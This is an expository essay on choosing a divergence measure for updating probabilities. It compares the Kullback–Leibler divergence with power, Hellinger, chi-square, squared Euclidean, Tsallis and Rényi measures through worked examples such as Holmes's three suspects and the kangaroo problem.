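# Alternative divergence measures for probability updating and the case for the logarithmic relative entropy

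## What does it mean to update to the nearest distribution, and which measures compete?

Probability updating means revising degrees of belief when new information arrives. On the Bayesian view, a probability measures how strongly a person believes a proposition, or ought to, on a scale from 0 to 1. A probability distribution divides a total of 1 among mutually exclusive possibilities. The prior, q, is the distribution a person holds before the information arrives, and the posterior, p, is the one they hold afterwards.

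One way to update a prior q to a posterior p is to treat the information as a constraint on p and choose the distribution nearest to q among those that satisfy it. This requires a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The usual choice is the logarithmic relative entropy, the sum of p log(p/q) over all possibilities, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951 and which many authors call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Many other measures exist, and they often give a different posterior from the same prior and constraint. Trésor, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Reformulation Invariance and the Axiomatic Foundations of Inference*, ask "why one divergence and not another?" and observe that authors usually choose based on convenience, performance, or axioms picked to single out a measure they already favour.

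### Information that conditioning cannot take in

Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, imagine a theft with four suspects, a, b, c and d, each with a prior probability of 0.25. If the evidence proves that the thief is a or b, ordinary conditioning sets the probabilities of c and d to zero and rescales those of a and b to 0.5 each. In general, after learning that an event E has happened, the new probability of A is q(A and E) divided by q(E), where q is the prior distribution.

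Now suppose the evidence only makes it likely that the thief is left-handed. The investigator sets that probability at 0.8, and the left-handed suspects are a and b. The evidence rules nobody out, so there is no event among the four possibilities to condition on. Jeffrey conditioning, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed for this situation, gives each cell of a partition (here, left-handed and right-handed) its new total and keeps the probabilities within each cell in their old ratios. The result is 0.4 each for a and b and 0.1 each for c and d. The rule is appropriate only if the evidence bears on handedness and on nothing else that separates a from b or c from d. The investigator has to judge whether that is so, and Diaconis and Zabell write that mathematics cannot help with this judgement.

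A second clue gives probability 0.7 that the thief is a woman, and the women are a and c. The evidence now sets new totals for two partitions, handedness and sex. If a has probability t, then b has 0.8 − t, c has 0.7 − t and d has t − 0.5, so every t from 0.5 to 0.7 fits the evidence. Jeffrey conditioning on handedness and then on sex gives a, b, c and d probabilities of 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06, and the reverse order gives the same result. The two orders agree here because the prior treats handedness and sex as independent. Diaconis and Zabell also construct a case where only one order meets both sets of totals.

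Many other kinds of information rule out distributions without ruling out any single outcome. A physicist may know the average energy of a system, which fixes an expected value. A forecaster may accept that if it rains there is a 90% chance of flooding, which fixes a conditional probability but not the chance of rain. Diaconis and Zabell describe a surgeon thinking about three upcoming operations who hears that another hospital had 80 successes in 100. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2025) adds intervals ("between 60% and 70%"), comparisons ("at least twice as likely") and short lists of candidate models.

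A Bayesian can reply that we should enlarge the space of possibilities to include the event "I receive this report" and then condition on that event. Someone with a good model of how such reports arise should do this. Without such a model, Diaconis and Zabell point out, the person must work out after the fact how probable the report was in combination with everything else, which is as much work as reassessing every belief from scratch. Dominiak and colleagues prove a stronger result. If an updating rule, on learning an event, never lowers the probability of a state inside the event and always lowers the probability of the states outside it, then some joint distribution over states and messages makes that rule an instance of Bayes' rule. So without independent knowledge of where reports come from, conditioning on the report can justify almost any update.

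### The recipe

Minimum-divergence updating uses a prior q, a set of distributions p that the information allows, and a divergence, which is a number that is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The posterior is the allowed distribution with the smallest divergence from q. If the information already allows q, the posterior is q.

Caticha (2021), in *Entropy, Information, and the Updating of Probabilities*, bases the recipe on a principle of minimal updating: change beliefs only as far as the new information requires. The number itself is a bookkeeping device. What the method needs is a ranking of candidate distributions from better to worse, and if the ranking is transitive one can represent it by assigning each candidate a number. Caticha credits this idea to the physicist John Skilling. (Caticha, like many physicists, flips the sign and maximises.)

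The recipe requires the person to accept the constraint in full. For a less trusted source, Dominiak and colleagues offer a weighted version that mixes the prior with the posterior the recipe would give. The recipe may also give more than one answer. A continuous and strictly convex divergence has exactly one minimum when the allowed set is closed and convex (convex means that any mixture of two allowed distributions is also allowed). With a finite list of candidate models, two can tie for the minimum. Dominiak and colleagues then need a tie-breaker, while Caticha accepts ties.

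Updating to the nearest distribution is easily confused with the maximum entropy method of the physicist Edwin Jaynes. In 1957 Jaynes proposed choosing, among distributions that satisfy a constraint, the one with the largest Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, a formula that contains no prior. For n outcomes and a uniform q, Σ p log(p/q) equals log n + Σ p log p, so Jaynes's answer coincides with the logarithmic update from a uniform prior. But he meant to assign probabilities for someone who had only the constraint and an underlying measure, not to revise beliefs they already held. Caticha (2003), in *Relative Entropy and Inductive Inference*, stresses this distinction and uses the separate label "ME" for updating. The terms are still used loosely, and *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) applies the name "MaxEnt" to the update rule.

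### f-divergences and Bregman divergences

Most of the competing measures belong to one of two classes. One class, the f-divergences, consists of sums over outcomes of the form Σ q f(p/q), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The sum is never negative, because the average of the ratios p/q, weighted by q, is Σ p = 1, and the average of a convex function is never below the function's value at the average. Setting f(x) = x log x gives the logarithmic relative entropy, f(x) = −log x gives the reversed relative entropy Σ q log(q/p), and f(x) = |x − 1| gives the total variation distance Σ |p − q|. Because |x − 1| is linear on each side of x = 1, several distributions can tie for nearest under total variation.

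A Bregman divergence is defined by a convex function φ of the whole distribution. It is the gap at p between φ and the tangent to φ at q. If φ is the sum of squares, each outcome contributes p² − q² − 2q(p − q) = (p − q)², and the total is the squared Euclidean distance Σ (p − q)². If φ is the sum of x log x, each outcome contributes p log(p/q) − (p − q). The p − q terms sum to zero because both distributions total 1, so the total is again the logarithmic relative entropy.

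Amari (2009), in *α-Divergence Is Unique, Belonging to Both f-Divergence and Bregman Divergence Classes*, considers measures that add up one term per outcome and shows that, for probability distributions, only the logarithmic relative entropy and its reversal are both f-divergences and Bregman divergences. (The reversed measure is a Bregman divergence if the tangent is drawn at the posterior instead of the prior.) Merging outcomes into coarser ones never increases an f-divergence, and Amari shows that among measures of this additive form only f-divergences have that guarantee. Squared Euclidean distance, which is a Bregman divergence, can increase. For example, two outcomes that each gain 0.1 in probability contribute 0.02 separately and 0.04 once merged.

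### The power family

Within the f-divergences, one family with a single adjustable number η contains most of the serious candidates:

D(η) = (Σ p^(η+1) q^(−η) − 1) / (η(η+1)).

The corresponding function is f(x) = (x^(η+1) − 1)/(η(η+1)), which is convex for every value of η because its second derivative, x^(η−1), is positive for all positive x. Statisticians call these measures power divergences, and *Uniform minimum risk equivariant estimates for moment condition models* (2019) credits them to Noel Cressie and Timothy Read (1984). In *Updating Probabilities* (2006), Caticha and Giffin derive the same family, with the sign reversed, from a requirement about independent systems.

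The familiar measures drop out by substitution.

At η = 1 the formula becomes ½(Σ p²/q − 1), which is half the chi-square divergence, since Σ (p − q)²/q = Σ p²/q − 1.

At η = −1/2 the denominator is −1/4, so the formula becomes 4(1 − Σ √(pq)). The squared Hellinger distance, Σ (√p − √q)², expands to 2 − 2Σ √(pq), so D(−1/2) is twice the squared Hellinger distance. Naudts (2019), in *Update of prior probabilities by minimal divergence*, puts a factor of ½ in front of the squared Hellinger distance. These constant factors don't change which distribution is nearest.

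At η = 0 the formula is 0/0, so its value there is defined by a limit. The term p^(η+1) q^(−η) equals p(p/q)^η, which for small η is close to p(1 + η log(p/q)). The sum minus 1 is then about η Σ p log(p/q). Dividing by η(η+1) and letting η go to 0 gives Σ p log(p/q), the logarithmic relative entropy.

The same method gives the limit at η = −1. If η = −1 + ε, each term becomes q(p/q)^ε, which is close to q(1 + ε log(p/q)) for small ε. The denominator is close to −ε, so the limit is Σ q log(q/p), the reversed relative entropy.

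Exchanging p and q turns η into −1 − η. Only η = −1/2 stays the same, so the Hellinger case is the only symmetric member. Authors disagree about which direction of the KL divergence is the "reverse" one. Dominiak and colleagues use "KL divergence" for Σ q log(q/p).

The choice of divergence affects the result of an update. For example, a quantity takes the values 1, 2 and 3 with prior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its mean is 1.7, and someone learns only that the mean is 2.2. Minimizing an f-divergence by calculus gives a distribution for which f′(p/q) is a straight-line function of the value. In the logarithmic case, the update multiplies the prior weights by a constant factor, here about 2.13, for each step up in value, and then rescales them.

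| Measure | η | Formula | Posterior for 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 1 | Σ (p − q)²/q | 0.213, 0.374, 0.413 |
| Logarithmic relative entropy | 0 | Σ p log(p/q) | 0.244, 0.312, 0.444 |
| Squared Hellinger | −1/2 | Σ (√p − √q)² | 0.258, 0.284, 0.458 |
| Reversed relative entropy | −1 | Σ q log(q/p) | 0.269, 0.262, 0.469 |
| Squared Euclidean | outside the family | Σ (p − q)² | 0.250, 0.300, 0.450 |

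All five posteriors have mean 2.2. As η falls, the probability of the middle value drops from 0.374 to 0.262, and the probabilities of both ends rise. Squared Euclidean distance leaves the middle value's probability unchanged and moves 0.25 from the lowest value to the highest. It is hard to argue from these numbers that one posterior is rational and the other four are mistaken, which is why the debate turns to more pointed examples.

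### Measures that give the same update

Two measures do not compete if one is an increasing function of the other, because both rank all distributions in the same order and pick the same nearest one. For example, the square of the logarithmic relative entropy gives the same updates as the unsquared version. *On Minimum Divergence for Distribution Reconstruction* (2026) uses this square as an example of a measure outside the Bregman class. Trésor and colleagues build their whole theory on the fact that different measures can produce the same ranking. They treat the ranking as the basic object and a divergence as one of many scales that reproduce it.

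The most important case concerns two names that loom large in physics. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi generalised Shannon's entropy to (1/(1−α)) log Σ p^α. The physicist Constantino Tsallis built an alternative statistical mechanics on (Σ p^α − 1)/(1−α), a form that, as Ilić, Korbel and colleagues (2021), in *An overview of generalized entropic forms*, recount, information theorists had introduced some twenty years earlier. Each has a relative version that compares p with a prior. With α = η + 1, the relative Tsallis entropy is

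(Σ p^α q^(1−α) − 1)/(α−1) = α D(η),

and the Rényi divergence, in the definition that van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, use, is

(1/(α−1)) log Σ p^α q^(1−α) = (1/η) log(1 + η(η+1) D(η)).

For positive α, the Rényi and Tsallis divergences both increase with the power divergence D(η), so all three give the same posterior when the index and the constraint are the same. *Rényi divergence and the central limit theorem* (2016) also notes this relation between Rényi and Tsallis. The shared posterior matches the one from Hellinger at α = 1/2, from chi-square at α = 2, and from the logarithmic measure as α tends to 1. Some versions of Tsallis's theory use a different constraint, replacing the ordinary average with one that weights outcomes by a power of their probability. This changes the information the constraint expresses as well as the measure.

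This equivalence undermines the popular argument that additivity is a reason to prefer one measure for updating. The Rényi divergence of two independent systems taken together is the sum of their separate divergences, while the Tsallis version has an extra product term. Additivity would therefore favour Rényi over Tsallis, yet both always give the same update. In 2003 Caticha remarked that requiring additivity narrows a continuum of entropies equivalent to these down to the logarithmic measure and its reversal. That is true of the power formula as written, but taking Rényi's logarithm restores additivity at every positive index without changing any posterior, so additivity restricts the measure's scale but not how it ranks distributions.

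Two more measures, the Hellinger distance and the Fisher–Rao geodesic distance, come from geometry. The square roots of a distribution's probabilities have squares that add to 1, so they are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1. The Hellinger distance is the length of the straight line between two such points. The Fisher–Rao distance is proportional to the length of the shortest path between them along the surface, which equals the angle whose cosine is Σ √(pq). The longer the straight line, the longer the shortest path, so the two measures give the same updates.

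### What recommends the rivals

The Hellinger measure, Σ (√p − √q)², is the closest of these to a distance in the everyday sense. It is symmetric, and its square root satisfies the triangle inequality, which the logarithmic measure does not. It also never exceeds 2, whereas the logarithmic measure is infinite whenever a candidate p gives some probability to an outcome that the prior q excluded. If the constraint forces probability onto such an outcome, the logarithmic measure cannot rank the candidates, but Hellinger can. Caticha answered in 2003 that a prior of zero expresses certainty, and that anyone less than certain should have assigned a small positive probability.

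Squared Euclidean distance is the square of ordinary straight-line distance, and finding the nearest point is a least-squares problem, which is convenient to compute. It is also linked to scoring rules, which penalise a probability forecast according to what turns out to be true. Chi-square is similarly convenient because its condition for the nearest distribution is linear, though solving the linear equations alone can give negative probabilities. The reversed relative entropy is familiar from statistics because, when q is the set of observed frequencies, minimising Σ q log(q/p) is the same as choosing the p that makes the data most probable.

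Physicists are interested in the Tsallis and Rényi measures for a different reason. Suppose the constraint fixes the mean of some quantity x, such as energy. The logarithmic update multiplies the prior by an exponential in x. Other members of the power family multiply it by (a + bx)^(1/η), where the constants a and b depend on the constraint. At η = −1/2 this multiplier is 1/(a + bx)², which for positive a and b falls off far more slowly than an exponential and leaves a heavy tail, with appreciable probability on very large values of x. Ilić and colleagues say the measures appeal to physicists because of complex systems with strong interactions and correlations, which may never reach all their possible states and which standard statistical mechanics describes poorly. They add that the physics community has not fully accepted the approach. Even if the resulting curve fits such a system, a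 further argument is needed to show that a person should revise beliefs in the same way.

### Examples and axioms

Critics judge an updating rule in two ways. They can work out what the rule recommends in a particular case and ask whether a sensible person could accept it, or they can state axioms that any reasonable rule should satisfy and prove which measures satisfy them. John Shore and Rodney Johnson took the axiomatic approach in 1980, placing requirements on the updating method itself. Trésor and colleagues continue this approach with a sequence of requirements that narrows the candidates from f-divergences to the power family and then to the logarithmic measure.

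The two standards are less separate than they seem. Following Skilling, Caticha treats axioms as generalised examples: he finds cases where the right posterior is already known and discards every measure that gets them wrong. In 2021 he defended the logarithmic measure on the grounds that "all other candidates demonstrably fail to perform as desired". This argument works only if the calculations are correct and the right posterior in each case is beyond serious doubt. In 2003 Caticha found a case that supports a different measure. A person believes two systems are correlated, then learns that they are independent but learns nothing new about either one separately. It seems natural to keep the old probabilities for each system and multiply them. Generalising from this case, instead of his usual one about systems that start out independent, leads to the reversed relative entropy. He found the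 two axioms equally compelling but incompatible.

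## Which measures reproduce Bayesian and Jeffrey conditioning?

Conditioning is a good first test of the measures because most people already agree on the right answer. If evidence changes the probabilities of the cells of a partition but not the relative probabilities of the outcomes within each cell, Jeffrey conditioning gives the posterior. Bayesian conditioning is the special case in which one cell gets probability 1.

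*Symmetry and partial belief geometry* (Lukits 2021) gives an example in which Sherlock Holmes has three suspects, Mr R, Ms S and Ms T, with prior probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. New evidence convinces him that the culprit is male with probability 1/2. Mr R is the only man, so his probability must rise to 1/2, and the two women share the other half. Ms S was initially three times as likely as Ms T. Jeffrey conditioning keeps that ratio and gives (1/2, 3/8, 1/8). Minimizing squared Euclidean distance subtracts 1/12 from each woman's probability and gives (1/2, 5/12, 1/12), which makes Ms S five times as likely as Ms T. Lukits notes that Jeffrey conditioning has critics, but its only premise here is that the evidence concerns the culprit's sex and nothing else.

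These are the distances from Holmes's prior to each of the two posteriors:

| Measure | (1/2, 3/8, 1/8) | (1/2, 5/12, 1/12) |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic relative entropy | 0.0589 | 0.0690 |
| Reversed relative entropy | 0.0566 | 0.0715 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.0288 | 0.0349 |
| Chi-square | 0.1250 | 0.1389 |
| Total variation | 0.3333 | 0.3333 |
| Squared Euclidean | 0.0451 | 0.0417 |

### Why the f-divergences pass

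The table compares only two candidates, but a short proof covers all of them. Suppose a cell has prior total Q and the constraint gives it a new total P. The weights q/Q of the outcomes in the cell add up to 1. Jensen's inequality, which puts the average of a convex function at or above the function's value at the average, then gives

Σ q f(p/q) = Q Σ (q/Q) f(p/q) ≥ Q f(Σ (q/Q)(p/q)) = Q f(P/Q),

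where the sums run over the outcomes in the cell. The right-hand side depends only on the two totals, so it is the same for every candidate. If f is strictly convex, a candidate reaches this lower bound only when p/q is the same for every outcome in the cell. That common ratio must be P/Q, so p = qP/Q, which is Jeffrey conditioning. For the two women P/Q is (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4, and their new probabilities are 3/8 and 1/8.

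Every function f in the power family is strictly convex, so the Hellinger measure, which belongs to that family, reproduces both Bayesian and Jeffrey conditioning. The relative Tsallis and Rényi entropies also do so at every positive index, because they give the same updates as members of the family. Kostecki (2014), in *Lüders' and quantum Jeffrey's rules as entropic projections*, credits the general result to Diaconis and Zabell. Naudts proves the Hellinger case separately. Strict convexity matters because the two posteriors in the table tie under total variation, which lacks it.

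The same proof covers Bayes' theorem if hypotheses and data are put in one space of possibilities, with each possible observation as a cell. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased, and the biased coin has an 80% chance of heads. The prior gives 0.25 to "fair and heads", 0.4 to "biased and heads", 0.25 to "fair and tails" and 0.1 to "biased and tails". Seeing heads raises the probability of the heads cell to 1 and lowers the probability that the coin is fair from 0.5 to 0.25/0.65, or about 0.385. Minimizing squared Euclidean distance instead splits the 0.35 removed from tails equally between the two heads cases, which gives "fair" a probability of 0.425.

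Kostecki carries out this derivation for the logarithmic measure, following work by Caticha and Giffin. In their 2006 paper, Caticha and Giffin conclude that the logarithmic method contains Bayesian updating as a special case and that the Rényi and Tsallis entropies are ruled out. Their case against those entropies must rest on something other than Bayesian updating, because the relative versions of both also contain it as a special case.

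The reversed relative entropy, like every member of the power family with η below −1, reproduces strict conditioning only as a limit. If Holmes proves that Mr R is innocent, every distribution that fits the evidence gives him probability 0, and the term q log(q/p) is infinite for all of them, so none is nearest. If Mr R keeps a small probability ε, the reversed measure gives the women ¾(1 − ε) and ¼(1 − ε), and these approach the Bayesian answer of 3/4 and 1/4 as ε shrinks to zero. This limit is acceptable to anyone who thinks that evidence never justifies complete certainty. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Inertial Updating*, avoid the infinite term by considering functions that stay finite at zero, such as −log(ax + b) with a and b positive.

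### Where squared distance goes wrong

Minimizing squared Euclidean distance also fails to reproduce ordinary conditioning. When Holmes clears Mr R, this method adds 1/6 to each woman's probability and gives (0, 2/3, 1/3), whereas Bayesian conditioning gives (0, 3/4, 1/4).

Naudts shows that if the total probability of a cell with n outcomes changes from Q to P, the squared-distance update adds (P − Q)/n to each outcome, whatever its prior probability. In a cell that gains probability, this mixes the old distribution with a uniform one and moves the ratios between outcomes closer to 1. The ratio between the women, for example, falls from 3:1 to 2:1 when Mr R is cleared. In a cell that loses probability, the ratios move further from 1, and in the original example the ratio rises to 5:1. Dominiak and colleagues remark in 2023 that the equal shares resemble experimental findings that people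 neglect base rates and lean towards uniform distributions, but the resemblance holds only for cells that gain probability. They also call squared distance "always non-Bayesian", which is slightly too strong, since Naudts shows that it agrees with Bayesian updating when the prior gives all outcomes within each cell equal probability.

Equal subtraction can also produce negative probabilities. Suppose the evidence raises Mr R's probability to 0.9. Subtracting equal amounts from the women would put Ms T at −0.117, so the nearest permitted distribution by squared distance is (0.9, 0.1, 0). Holmes would have to conclude that Ms T is certainly innocent, on evidence that does nothing to distinguish her from Ms S. Jeffrey conditioning gives (0.9, 0.075, 0.025). Naudts's theorem includes a condition that excludes such cases. For Holmes's prior, it amounts to keeping Mr R's new probability at or below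 2/3, because above that, minimizing squared distance always sets Ms T's probability to zero.

The effect of updating by squared distance is also hard to reverse. If the evidence against Mr R collapses and his probability returns to 1/3, Jeffrey conditioning restores Holmes's original probabilities. Squared distance instead moves him from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to about (0.333, 0.383, 0.283), which makes Ms T much more suspect than she was before any evidence was found.

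Squared distance fails in a different way when Holmes describes the possibilities in more detail. Lukits has him split the case in which Ms T is guilty according to whether the pound fell against gold in the last 24 hours. The price of the pound has nothing to do with the crime, so the split should make no difference. But if it divides her probability of 1/6 into two cases of 1/12, and Mr R then rises to 1/2, minimizing squared distance subtracts 1/18 from each of the other three outcomes. Ms S ends at 4/9 instead of 5/12, and Ms T at 1/18 instead of 1/12. With ten equal cases, Ms S ends at about 0.485 and Ms T at about 0.015, and Ms T's total approaches zero as Holmes adds more cases. Every strictly convex f-divergence gives Ms S 3/8 and Ms T 1/8, however he splits the case.

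Splitting can also provide an argument for the 3:1 ratio that doesn't mention divergences. If we divide Ms S's 1/2 into three equal cases of 1/6 by some irrelevant fact and leave Ms T's 1/6 whole, the women's cell contains four equally probable cases that the evidence doesn't distinguish. A rule that treats equal cases alike must give each a quarter of the remaining half, or 1/8, so Ms S's three cases total 3/8. If irrelevant splits make no difference, the same answer must hold for the original three suspects. This argument covers ratios of whole numbers, and continuity extends it to other ratios. Lukits states the general version without proof: keeping ratios is equivalent to ignoring irrelevant splits and treating outcomes alike whatever their labels. Squared distance also gives Ms S 3/8 under this split, but it gives her 5/12 or 4/9 if Holmes lists the possibilities in other ways.

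A defender of squared distance can still argue, on grounds of accuracy, that a person should minimise the expected squared error of their probabilities. That argument needs separate treatment, but it would have to justify letting Holmes's verdict on Ms T depend on whether he had thought about the price of the pound.

### Do other Bregman divergences keep the ratios?

Lukits claims that "many other Bregman divergences" keep the ratios, as the logarithmic measure does, but he omits the proof for brevity.

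For a single partition he is right. For example, the divergence generated by φ = p₁² + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃ uses squared distance for Mr R and the logarithmic formula for the two women. Once the evidence fixes Mr R's probability, his term is the same for every candidate distribution, and the remaining terms keep the women at 3:1. But if the evidence instead raises Ms T's probability to 1/2, Jeffrey conditioning keeps Mr R and Ms S at 2:3 and gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), while the mixed divergence gives about (0.152, 0.348, 0.5).

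The claim fails if a measure must preserve ratios on every partition. The argument below assumes at least three outcomes with positive prior probabilities, and a function φ that is strictly convex and differentiable wherever all probabilities are positive. The divergence uses the tangent to φ at the prior, and the update chooses the posterior that minimises the divergence. φ need not be a sum of separate terms for each outcome.

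1. Let g_ij(p) be the rate at which φ changes when a little probability moves from outcome j to outcome i. Moving probability between two outcomes in the same cell doesn't violate the constraint, so at the nearest distribution such a move cannot reduce the divergence. This means that g_ij(p) = g_ij(q).

2. Choose a partition in which i and j share a cell and every other outcome has a cell of its own. The new totals can be anything, and keeping ratios means that p and q have the same ratio of i to j. So g_ij has the same value at any two distributions that agree on this ratio. It is a function of the ratio alone, G_ij(p_i/p_j).

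3. Moving probability from k to j and then from j to i has the same effect as moving it from k to i. Writing x for p_i/p_j and y for p_j/p_k, this gives G_ij(x) + G_jk(y) = G_ik(xy) for all positive x and y.

4. A differentiable convex function has continuous derivatives, and the only continuous solutions of this equation are G_ij(x) = c log x + b_ij, with the same c for every pair. It follows that φ is c Σ p log p plus a linear function. The linear part has no gap from its own tangent, so it drops out, and the divergence is c Σ p log(p/q), with c positive because φ is convex.

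So the logarithmic relative entropy is, up to a constant factor, the only differentiable Bregman divergence that preserves probability ratios within the cells of every partition. The argument fails at step 3 when there are only two outcomes, but in that case fixing one probability fixes the other, so there is nothing to test.

Ordinary conditioning alone forces the same result if φ also stays finite and differentiable among the remaining outcomes when others have probability zero. After learning "i or j", the posterior depends only on the prior ratio of i to j, so the conclusion of step 2 follows from step 1. If φ is twice differentiable, drawing the tangent at the posterior instead of the prior adds only one measure, the reversed relative entropy, because a similar argument again gives Σ p log p.

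Published theorems give the same answer for measures that sum one term per outcome. Dominiak and colleagues (2025) prove that such a measure must be an f-divergence if it preserves probability ratios. By Amari's theorem, the only f-divergences that are also Bregman divergences are the logarithmic measure and its reversal.

A well-known theorem could make Lukits's claim look safer than it is. Naudts describes a result by Banerjee, Guo and Wang that a conditional expectation is the best prediction of a quantity under any Bregman divergence, just as it is under squared error. But predicting a quantity when the probabilities are already known is a different problem from choosing new probabilities. Naudts points out that the theorem covers only quantities that are functions of the one measured, and his own squared-distance update departs from the usual conditional probabilities.

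### Does maximising Tsallis entropy conflict with Bayes?

In the abstract of *Nonadditive entropy maximization is inconsistent with Bayesian updating* (2014), the physicist Steve Pressé argues that maximising nonadditive entropies is incompatible with Bayesian updating, and illustrates this with special cases. Nonadditive entropies, such as Tsallis's, have an extra product term for independent systems. Yet relative Tsallis entropy gives the Bayesian answer at every positive index, by Jensen's inequality.

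The conflict depends on whether the entropy contains a prior. Tsallis's original formula contains none, so if Holmes maximises it with Mr R at 1/2, he gets (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), even though his prior made Ms S the stronger of the other two suspects. This conflicts with conditioning on his prior, but Shannon's entropy gives the same answer, so the conflict comes from leaving out the prior, not from nonadditivity. The relative versions of both entropies include the prior, and both give (1/2, 3/8, 1/8).

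The abstract does not specify which formula Pressé means, and related papers use both. Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2015), in *Reply to C. Tsallis' Comment on our "Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions"*, write the logarithmic entropy with a prior and insist that advance knowledge of a system belongs in the prior, not in a changed formula. Oikonomou and Bagci (2018), in *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data and incorrect updating*, start from Rényi's entropy without a prior and introduce the relative version only to make the continuous case independent of the choice of coordinates. Pessoa, Arderucio Costa and Pressé (2022), in *Revisiting Claims in "Black Hole Entropy"*, define entropy with a prior and cite the 2014 paper among works reporting that other entropies are unsuitable for inference. Relative Tsallis entropy does get conditioning right, though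 a reader could easily take this to mean that it doesn't.

What counts as Bayesian is also somewhat ambiguous. In the abstract, Pressé describes the maximum entropy method as a special case of Bayesian inference about which probabilistic model is correct, and objects that nobody has established the same for nonadditive entropies. The Holmes example tests the opposite relation, whether conditioning is a special case of minimising a divergence. Relative Tsallis entropy could satisfy one relation but not the other, so Pressé may be right about model inference without contradicting the result proved with Jensen's inequality.

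Oikonomou and Bagci raise a related objection to Rényi's entropy. Shore and Johnson's subset independence axiom requires that treating part of a system through its own conditional probabilities gives the same result as treating it within the whole. They conclude that Rényi's entropy violates this axiom while Tsallis's satisfies it. This is puzzling, because maximising either entropy gives the same distribution whenever the index and the constraint are the same. Oikonomou and Bagci acknowledge this, but reply that the axioms apply to the entropy formula before maximisation.

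Their test checks whether changing the probability of one outcome affects the difference in slope between two others. For Tsallis it doesn't. For Rényi the logarithm multiplies every slope by a common factor, 1/Σ p^α, which depends on all the probabilities, so Rényi fails the test. But a common factor doesn't change where the maximum lies. The test detects whether the formula is a plain sum, which doesn't affect Holmes's answer. If the axiom is about inferences, two formulas that always lead to the same inference must both satisfy it or both violate it.

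### Which measures agree with Bayes, and where they part

Dominiak and colleagues approach the question through bets. Suppose Holmes can choose between a bet that pays £1 if Ms S is guilty and one that pays £4 if Ms T is. On his prior, the first is worth £0.50 on average and the second about £0.67, so he prefers the second. Both bets pay nothing if Mr R is guilty, so evidence only about whether Mr R is guilty gives Holmes no reason to change his preference. After Jeffrey conditioning, the bets are worth about £0.38 and £0.50, and he still prefers the second. After the squared-distance update, they are worth about £0.42 and £0.33, so he prefers the first.

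In their 2025 paper, Dominiak and colleagues turn this into an axiom. If two options differ only inside an event, learning only that event's probability must not change which one a person prefers. A minimum-distance rule satisfies the axiom exactly when it preserves the ratios between probabilities inside the event and the ratios between those outside it. They then prove that if the axiom holds, a smooth, strictly convex measure that adds up one term per outcome must be an f-divergence. If the axiom holds for only one prior, their proof fixes the formula only over a limited range. With Holmes's prior, the range stops at 2/3 for Mr R, 3/4 for Ms S and 1/2 for Ms T. The restriction disappears if the axiom holds for every prior.

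Their 2023 paper had already identified a large class of measures that agree with Bayes, of the form −Σ q σ(p/q) with σ strictly concave and strictly increasing. The 2025 definition drops the requirement that σ be increasing, which is unnecessary and, read literally, excludes the logarithmic relative entropy, because its σ(x) = −x log x decreases for x > 1/e.

All members of this class give the same update on evidence about a single event, even when the evidence is vague. If Holmes learns only that Mr R's probability lies between 0.5 and 0.7, every member raises it from the prior of 1/3 to 0.5, the nearest permitted value, and keeps the ratio of the women's probabilities unchanged. But Dominiak and colleagues also prove that with three or more outcomes, any two members that aren't rescaled versions of each other give different updates for some piece of information. This can happen when the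 information fixes the totals of two overlapping partitions at once, or when it offers a choice between two rival forecasts.

They give an example of the second kind. Alice and Bob share the prior (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) over three states of the economy. One research institute publishes the forecast (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), another publishes (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), and Alice and Bob both accept that one of the two is right. Alice uses the reversed relative entropy and adopts the first forecast. Bob uses the Hellinger measure and adopts the second, which is also nearer to the prior under the logarithmic measure. They now disagree enough to bet against each other, each expecting to gain, even though they started with the same beliefs and received the same public information. They would also both follow Jeffrey's rule if they learned the probability of a single event.

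The measures also give different results when the information is a comparison. Suppose Holmes learns only that Ms T is at least as likely to be guilty as Mr R. Under each of these measures, the nearest distribution makes the two equally likely to be guilty, but the measures disagree about Ms S, whom the information doesn't mention. The reversed relative entropy leaves her probability at 0.5, the Hellinger measure raises it to about 0.507, and the logarithmic measure raises it to about 0.515. Dominiak and colleagues propose an axiom that forbids any such change to outcomes outside the comparison, and single out the reversed measure as the member of the power family that satisfies it. This is awkward for anyone who recommends the logarithmic measure after rejecting squared distance for letting irrelevant details affect the answer. The logarithmic measure passes every conditioning test in the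 Holmes example, but it slightly raises the probability that one suspect is guilty when the information only compares the other two.

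## Do the measures keep unrelated traits independent?

Measures that give the same update when the evidence concerns one partition can give different updates when it sets totals for two at once. The best-known test of this kind is the kangaroo problem, which Steve Gull and John Skilling published in 1984 in work on reconstructing images. The problem is to estimate what share of kangaroos are left-handed beer drinkers, given that one third are left-handed, one third drink beer, and there is no information about whether the two traits are linked.

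Most people multiply the two shares and answer 1/9. *Kangaroos in Cambridge* (2022) describes how Gull and Skilling posed a version of the puzzle to one of its authors in 1987. He multiplied, explained that he had assumed the traits were independent, and was told that he had just applied the maximum entropy principle.

If x is the share with both traits, the two totals fix the rest of the table:

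| | Drinks beer | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-handed | x | 1/3 − x | 1/3 |
| Right-handed | 1/3 − x | 1/3 + x | 2/3 |
| Total | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

BenZvi's lecture notes, *The Principle of Maximum Entropy*, describe the two extremes, x = 0, where no left-handed kangaroo drinks beer, and x = 1/3, where they all do. Handedness and beer drinking are independent only at x = 1/9.

### The answer each measure gives

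The prior gives each of the four types a probability of 1/4, so p/q is 4p in every cell. Raising x slightly adds probability to two cells and takes the same amount from the other two. At the minimum of an f-divergence the effects cancel:

f′(4x) + f′(4(1/3 + x)) = 2f′(4(1/3 − x)).

For chi-square, f′ is a straight line, so the condition becomes x + (1/3 + x) = 2(1/3 − x), which gives x = 1/12. Squared Euclidean distance gives the same answer here because the prior is uniform.

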